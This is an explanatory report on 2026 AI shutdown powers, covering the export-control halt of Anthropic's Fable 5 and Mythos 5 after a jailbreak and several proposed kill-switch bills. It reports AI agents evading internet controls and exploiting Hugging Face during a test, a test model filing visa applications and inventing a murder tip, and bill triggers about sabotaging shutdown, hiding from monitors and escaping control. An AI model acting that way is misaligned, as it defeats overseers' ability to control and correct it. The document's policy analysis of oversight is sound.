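In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. The group argued that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI denied any violation. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods.

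The penalties are too small to make a company give up a valuable model. A $1 million penalty does not deter a breach worth more than that to the company, even if punishment is certain. SB 53's framework duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a company at that threshold takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours.

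## June 2026: The US government halts two deployed models

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department halted Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 under export control law, rather than under an AI law or a company promise. Export control law is meant to keep sensitive technology away from hostile countries. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the US government had never before used it to pull a commercial AI product off the market.

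Anthropic had released both models on June 9. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic described as better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations for defending computer systems. Fable 5 was the public version, with classifiers to block dangerous hacking requests.

### From a warning to a worldwide shutdown

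On Thursday evening, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that its researchers had found. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without explaining it.

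At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The company now needed a licence, "until further notice", to give any "foreign person" access to either model anywhere in the world, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable.

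The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but "foreign person" included anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, even those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Blocking by location, as OpenAI had done in Italy, would not have been enough, because a user's location does not reveal their nationality. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

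The order took effect immediately, and an identity check to screen out foreign nationals would have taken time to build, so Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Blocking every user abroad would not have been enough, because the order also barred foreign nationals in the United States. If a service has 50 million US users and one in 20 is a foreign national, the order bars 2.5 million of them, and an identity check that catches 99% of those people still misses 25,000.

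### What the shutdown did to customers

Earlier that month, Anthropic had given more than 150 organisations access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Many companies with access were using it to look for weaknesses in their own systems before attackers did. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, told Bloomberg Government that the halt left companies less time to prepare.

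The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the system the government wanted repaired. For the first two weeks, the directive had no exemption for people testing and fixing the models, which a stop meant to make a model safer would normally include.

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company, built its software for lawyers on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. On June 23 it sued the government, calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable and that the directive exceeded the government's powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls a week later, which made the case much less urgent,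 and there appears to be no public ruling.

Other customers may have had little recourse. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, points out that contracts typically compensate customers for short outages and may let them end the contract after very long ones. An 18-day suspension falls between the two.

### Two accounts of the danger

Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter gave no details of how this might happen.

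David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI czar, gave a fuller account on X the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner had bypassed the guardrails separating Fable from Mythos's hacking abilities, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused.

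The news site Semafor reported that the government may also have acted because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak, and that the company blocked access from inside China.

Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, the company wrote that the demonstration had found a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company suspected that no developer could yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It had aimed to make them narrow or expensive, and to catch misuse by monitoring. Testers from the US government, Britain and private organisations had worked on Fable's safeguards before the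 launch, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, frontier developers could hardly release anything new.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published 18 days later, added that in one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

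Anthropic ran these comparisons itself, but at least one outsider who read Amazon's report agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. On June 14, cybersecurity executives and experts sent the government an open letter asking it to lift the ban. Reuters counted more than 80 signatories and Bloomberg more than a hundred. Some had an interest in the outcome, since they worked for companies such as Google, a partner in Anthropic's cybersecurity programme.

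The comparisons are good evidence that this jailbreak added little danger. They do not show how much of Mythos's abilities a better one might unlock, and Anthropic considered Mythos too dangerous for general release. Officials who learned of the problem on Thursday night could reasonably have wanted a short pause while they investigated. But the case for a pause weakened once they had the report and the comparisons, and it does not explain why the order had to cover every foreigner in the world.

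According to Axios' source close to the company, Anthropic had notified the government of the planned release several times, and the government had raised no objection.

### Whether using a chatbot is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to firms selling chips or chipmaking equipment to China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), this letter stands out for its breadth because it covered all foreigners, whereas earlier letters named particular customers.

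Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied on two legal grounds. A 2018 statute allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation allows licence requirements when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The law firm found a factual basis for worrying about those users but no precedent for a worldwide control on that ground. A worldwide control also covers people with no obvious connection to Russian military intelligence, such as a Canadian lawyer using Fable in Toronto.

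Lawyers also disagreed about whether Anthropic had exported anything at all. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. Giving someone the model's weights would probably qualify, but ordinary users never receive them. They send a request to Anthropic's computers and get an answer back.

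The department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

The government has two possible answers. One is that foreign laboratories can train their own models on a model's outputs, so access eventually gives away the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* rejects this by comparing models with ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from the finished program, yet the deemed export rule covers only the source code. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't bring a finished program under the rule, it is hard to see why it should bring in access to a model.

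The other theory comes from the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who suggested in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that some of the models' answers could themselves be controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to develop equipment for cyberattacks. This theory avoids the problem of access, because the user receives the answer. But it would support a ban on all use only if Anthropic's filters could not block such answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could. The letter also restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any dangerous class of answers.

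Some export lawyers were more sympathetic to the government. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out the case that export controls have always covered software and intangible technology, and that they exist to govern civilian products with military uses, such as frontier models. This is a good argument for some control over such models, but it does not settle whether the present rules cover a conversation with one. The department's own earlier opinions count heavily against reading the rules that way.

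### The missing parts of the clause

On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the order but kept the right to impose it again. The letters of June 12 and June 30 both left out much of what makes a conditional cessation clause predictable.

| Part | Order of June 12 | Reimposition under the letter of June 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | Changed circumstances or a broken commitment |
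| Standard | "Unacceptable" risk, with no measure | No defined criteria |
| Judge | Commerce Department | Commerce Department |
| Appeal | Licence application, but no known appeal procedure | No promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal |
| Exit condition | None stated | None stated |

The lack of a stated condition for ending the halt mattered most at first, because officials described different conditions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that on June 12 one official told reporters the model had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. The next day Sacks wrote that the administration wanted to lift the order once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak, and that "the ball is in Anthropic's court". Anthropic could work on the jailbreak by training a better filter, but it could do little about the security of government computers.

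On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the missing terms. In their letter, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked what evidence the department had, whether it had tested other models against the same standard, what would end the restriction and who would decide. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 statute prescribes for identifying emerging technologies.

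Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, answered part of this at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said there had been no interagency review because such letters did not need one. He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call. Asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body.

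### How the models came back

Mythos had fewer safeguards than Fable but returned first, presumably because the government could choose its users. On June 26 Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and its own foreign staff. Lutnick could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable, which was meant for everyone, had to wait for a technical fix.

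Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. But the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming.

Blocking 99% of single attempts would not by itself stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, somebody who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker, and its monitoring might notice repeated attempts. The 99% figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report, so it gives little information about the next jailbreak.

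In return for the lifting, Anthropic made three commitments, which DW lists from Lutnick's letter of June 30:

- to detect and address security risks proactively
- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- to report malicious activity to the government

Anthropic also announced more specific plans to give government testers earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to let them test the safeguards. It would quickly share information about serious jailbreaks, provide computing power for joint research and work towards a voluntary industry standard. Spencer Fane notes that the exact terms of the commitments behind the letter remain undisclosed. The public therefore cannot tell how quickly Anthropic must fix a problem, or what would count as failing to detect one.

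According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". An outside test is better evidence than the company's word alone, although CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the order, and the public knows its verdict through Anthropic. If the account is accurate, the verdict is also awkward for the government, which ordered the shutdown because the safeguards were supposedly weak. CAISI may have judged them strong overall and still thought that one gap needed closing, but no published finding explains the discrepancy.

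Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, writing that Anthropic had taken steps "to address the risks", as Frenkel and Swanson reported. Fable returned on July 1, 19 days after the shutdown. Two months later, when asked at a public event whether he trusted Amodei, Lutnick replied that the administration trusted Anthropic and that "they've done what we asked", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

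### Precedent and due process

Most of the critics accepted that a government should be able to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic itself wanted the government to have this power, under a statute with a fair and transparent process. AI Village, a group of security researchers that helped draft the open letter, acknowledged in *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) that states have a right to regulate companies. It objected to how the government had used that power.

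Rozenshtein thought the legal authority was plausible but called the letter "standardless". Without a known standard, a company cannot prepare to comply, and its rivals cannot tell whether the government will halt their models too. An administration official told Axios that other models did not reach Mythos's level, but that any future model that did would have to go through the administration. An executive order signed ten days before the shutdown had expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

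The lack of a standard also makes it harder to rule out favouritism or revenge. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection with the export order, but Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the order. In August a federal judge found that the blacklisting was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The ruling did not concern the export order, but the government could have answered the suspicion much better if it had published criteria and applied them to every developer.

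Export law offered more transparent options. Mayer Brown suggested that once the department knew which technical features worried it, it could publish a temporary control on every model with those features. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would measure how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak would score low on the first two. A common scale would make such disputes easier to settle, but somebody would still have to decide which score justifies a halt.

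The order may also affect how willing companies are to cooperate with government testers. An unnamed cybersecurity lawyer asked Bloomberg Government why a developer would volunteer for testing if it thought the results were wrong and could lead to a shutdown. Kessler suggested the opposite effect at the July hearing, saying companies now knew that the department had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. Both effects could occur together if a developer submits its models for testing to avoid an order but shares less about their weaknesses.

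The administration had already asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 model first to a small group of approved customers. OpenAI agreed but called the arrangement a short-term step. In August, a group of senators asked the administration to explain its policy on limiting access to models and to do so within 30 days. They argued in the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that a rigorous and predictable process ultimately required a statute.

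## July to December 2026: Proposals for standing shutdown powers

No US statute expressly lets the government halt a dangerous AI model, which is partly why the June directive had to rely on export law. Starting in July, lawmakers proposed several such powers, but Congress had passed none of them by early December.

### The incidents behind the proposals

In July, OpenAI disclosed that hundreds of its agents had bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet during a test, then exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems, according to China Daily's *California governor calls for 'kill switch' for AI models* (2026). Days later, sponsors introduced the first shutdown bill and cited the hack, Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports.

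Anthropic reported incidents of its own in the autumn. According to AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), one of Anthropic's test models had sent the State Department 20 visa applications, one in May and 19 in August, none of which reached review. Philadelphia police received a murder tip that an Anthropic model had made up.

The OpenAI agents and the model that applied for visas were both still in testing, so a power that only delays a model's public release would not have prevented either incident.

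### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced their bill on July 23. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the largest AI companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. The secretary of homeland security could order a company to use that ability after determining, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, that one of four things had happened:

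- the system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage
- it concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- it escaped control, which includes pursuing any goal that its developer or operator did not intend

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". Under the bill's text, the power applies only after an incident has occurred, not when officials merely foresee a danger, but three of the four triggers require no harm. Read literally, the last trigger covers a customer service agent that has learned to end calls quickly instead of solving problems. The secretary's response would have to be proportionate,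 which should rule out a shutdown in such a case. However, the bill sets no standard of proof for deciding that an incident took place.

The jailbreak behind the June directive probably would not have qualified, because people had tricked the model and it had not pursued a goal of its own.

The bill may also not cover the Hugging Face hack. Each trigger applies only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the red-teaming ended when the agents reached the internet. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could answer that the whole episode took place during a test. A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, has a narrower exclusion. Its trigger for a model that deceives its developer exempts only tests designed to elicit deception, according to the forum post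 *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Similar wording in the Kill Switch Act would remove most of the doubt.

The bill applies to companies that sell online access to a system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power and that earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year. The government could probably also halt a large model that a qualifying company uses only internally. A start-up with an equally dangerous model and no sales would be exempt unless the department changed the definitions, which it must update every year.

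After an order, the company must preserve the model's weights, notify users where practicable and confirm that it has complied. The department must then verify this by audit, inspection or other means. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The department has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, though the bill gives the court no deadline. The bill sets no maximum length for a shutdown and no condition for ending one.

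A company that disobeyed an order could have to pay up to $20 million a day, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. A system with annual revenue above $7.3 billion brings in more than that each day, so for the most successful products the government would have to rely on its other remedy, a civil suit by the attorney general.

### California's order

On September 18, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to advance plans for a kill switch, though the order did not itself create a power to halt a model. The order also sped up the state's work on independent audits and outside oversight of AI safety, and gave officials two months to convene experts and recommend stronger laws.

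According to China Daily, the options included requiring developers to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and having independent third parties prepare their safety plans. The second would be a significant change because SB 53, the state's existing law, lets each developer write its own framework. The order did not specify who could activate a kill switch, on what evidence or for how long. New legal duties for developers would generally need legislation.

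### Bills that control release

Senators Michael Bennet and Peter Welch released the AI Regulator Act on September 23. It would create a Federal Digital Commission to review the most advanced models before public release. If a model posed a potential catastrophic risk and lacked adequate safeguards, the commission could pause its distribution for up to six months or until the safeguards were in place, according to Quasa's *AI Regulator Act* (2026).

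This is the only one of these proposals known to combine a time limit with an exit condition. It is less clear what would happen if the safeguards were still missing after six months. The commission might refuse to certify the model, which is a separate decision. But if it had already certified it, the model could apparently go on sale with the danger unresolved.

The senators' press release, carried by Targeted News Service, gives a maximum penalty of 15% of a company's worldwide revenue for the previous year. That is five times the EU's maximum percentage for general-purpose models. A company that ignored a six-month pause could still take in more from the forbidden model than the maximum fine, if its revenue otherwise stayed level and the model brought in more than 30% of revenue during those months.

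Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further and require approval before any advanced model is released. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that independent verification organisations would examine models and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the system. Because approval would come first, the government could keep a model off the market without proving an emergency.

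Under the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, government evaluators inside AI companies would test models before internal or external deployment. The commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let the agency ban fully automated AI research.

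The sponsors promise emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", along with civil penalties and due process, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The emergency power would start almost immediately, but most of the act would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, then until mid-2028 the secretary could halt models without most of the new standards and evaluations meant to guide such decisions.

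| | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Regulator Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One of four kinds of incident | Potential catastrophic risk without adequate safeguards | Serious and immediate danger, or unacceptable risk before release | Lack of approval |
| Who decides | Homeland security secretary | New commission | Commerce secretary | New Commerce Department regulator |
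| Evidence | Secretary's determination | Review before release | Tests by government evaluators | Reviews by independent organisations |
| Longest halt | No limit | Six months | None given in the sponsors' announcement | Until approval |
| Appeal | Petition within 48 hours, appeals court within 60 days | Ordinary court review, presumably | "Due process" promised | Ordinary court review, presumably |
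| Internal use | Probably covered, except structured tests | Not covered by the pause | Covered | Not covered by the approval rule |
| Status | In committee | Proposal released in September | Discussion draft of December 2 | Introduced |

Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that AI bills, including those on kill switches, were still in committee in December. Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress convenes in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Of the three broad frontier bills (SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER), only the SAFE AI Act had a Republican sponsor.

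### What companies already have to do

On October 9, after Anthropic's disclosures, a White House task force called the Superintelligence Force acted without waiting for Congress. It told all AI companies that they must report safety incidents without delay, contain the damage, and work with the affected organisations to fix it. One of the task force's three leaders is Andrew Ferguson, who chaired the FTC when it cancelled the Rytr order.

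The October rules impose no general duty to halt a model, though a company may have to stop an agent to contain damage. According to AiSeek, the administration has not specified how it would punish a company that fails to report.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, is voluntary. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before those standards are set.

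The Accord sets no specific penalty for a company that misses these dates, and hiring an auditor does not oblige a company to act on bad findings. The FTC might be able to treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, but that would be a slow way to deal with a dangerous model.

The administration's informal power is probably a stronger incentive. Hashim and colleagues say that companies now in effect need its approval before releasing an advanced model. The government had not published the rules by mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, pointed out that outsiders did not know which models they covered or even who had access to them. A company that misses an audit deadline may therefore worry more about getting its next release approved than about a fine.

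### Acting before the evidence is complete

Supporters of emergency powers argue that AI is already causing harm. In August, Lieu said Congress must pass the Kill Switch Act in 2026 because advanced models were "already doing" unauthorised hacks, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, warned in September that governments might have little more than a year to put safeguards in place.

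An agent can attack many systems in the time an ordinary investigation takes, so a shutdown order that required full proof would often come too late. A low standard of proof leads to more mistaken shutdowns, but a short initial order reduces the harm they cause.

Suppose officials estimate a 10% chance that a model will cause $500 million of damage a day, while shutting it down would cost its users $20 million a day. The shutdown is justified because it prevents an expected $50 million of damage a day. If three days of tests then reduce the probability to 2%, the expected damage falls to $10 million a day, less than the cost of the shutdown, and officials should let the model run again. By then the shutdown has cost users $60 million. If it lasted 18 days because nobody had to review it, it would cost them $360 million. Officials should have to make a new case for each extension, because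 the evidence that justified the initial shutdown may no longer be enough.

Several commentators recommend something close to this. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* proposes a narrow emergency power with written determinations, strict time limits, proportionate measures and judicial review, and puts the burden of proof on the government throughout. It also warns that a power to halt models is of little use without a credible body to evaluate them. *Check Before Launch*, from the centrist think tank Third Way, recommends that decisions to block a model be time-limited and as reversible as possible.

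An expiry date protects a company better than a right of appeal. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company that receives a mistaken order has to persuade either the department that issued it or a court that has no deadline to rule. If the order expired after a few days, the government would have to justify extending it.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes two ways for the government to intervene. If an imminent threat outpaced the existing standards, the government could act at once, subject to prompt judicial review. Otherwise, it would go through the courts to halt a system's development, internal deployment or outside use. This division seems sensible, provided that "prompt" means within days, since the June shutdown ended before any court had ruled on it.

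### Political pressure on developers

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned in May that an administration might at first make its approval conditional on safeguards against cyberweapons and later ask why a model disagrees with federal policy. The institute prefers to keep the voluntary testing that CAISI already does.

This objection applies more to licensing than to emergency orders. A licensing body has leverage over developers whenever they want to release a model, and a delay can look like routine caution. For an emergency order, the government must describe a triggering event, which a court can examine. But a vague trigger weakens that protection. An official who disliked a chatbot's answers could try to present them as an unintended goal under the Kill Switch Act.

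Voluntary testing does not remove the risk of pressure either. Government testers had worked on Fable's safeguards before its launch, and the administration still halted Fable. In a September letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and other groups argued that companies decide how far voluntary commitments go. They asked for government-set standards and mandatory independent audits, with models examined before both internal and external deployment.

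A new law could also leave the government with too little power. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill would arguably make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. The Kill Switch Act could leave the government with too much power. It amends only the Homeland Security Act, so the Commerce Department could still use export controls and avoid the Act's triggers and appeals. To prevent that, Congress would also have to limit the department's existing export control power.

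### Testing the switch and protecting users

The Kill Switch Act requires companies to maintain a way to shut a model down, but not to rehearse using it. The department's more detailed shutdown standards would be voluntary. The bill also disregards a violation that results from a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. A company whose switch failed in an emergency could therefore argue that it had broken no rule.

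Regular drills would be a better safeguard. A company could move a small share of its traffic to an older model, measure how long that took and check that no agents kept running elsewhere. It could then repeat the drill with more traffic. Drills cannot reproduce every emergency. For example, turning off the developer's servers will not stop a model that has copied its weights to somebody else's computers.

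Drills would also show which customers cannot cope without the model. The bill requires the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure. When it writes its rules, the department must also consider milder measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one capability or switching to an earlier version. A slower or older model may be much better for a hospital than none, but the secretary could still order a complete shutdown without trying these measures first.
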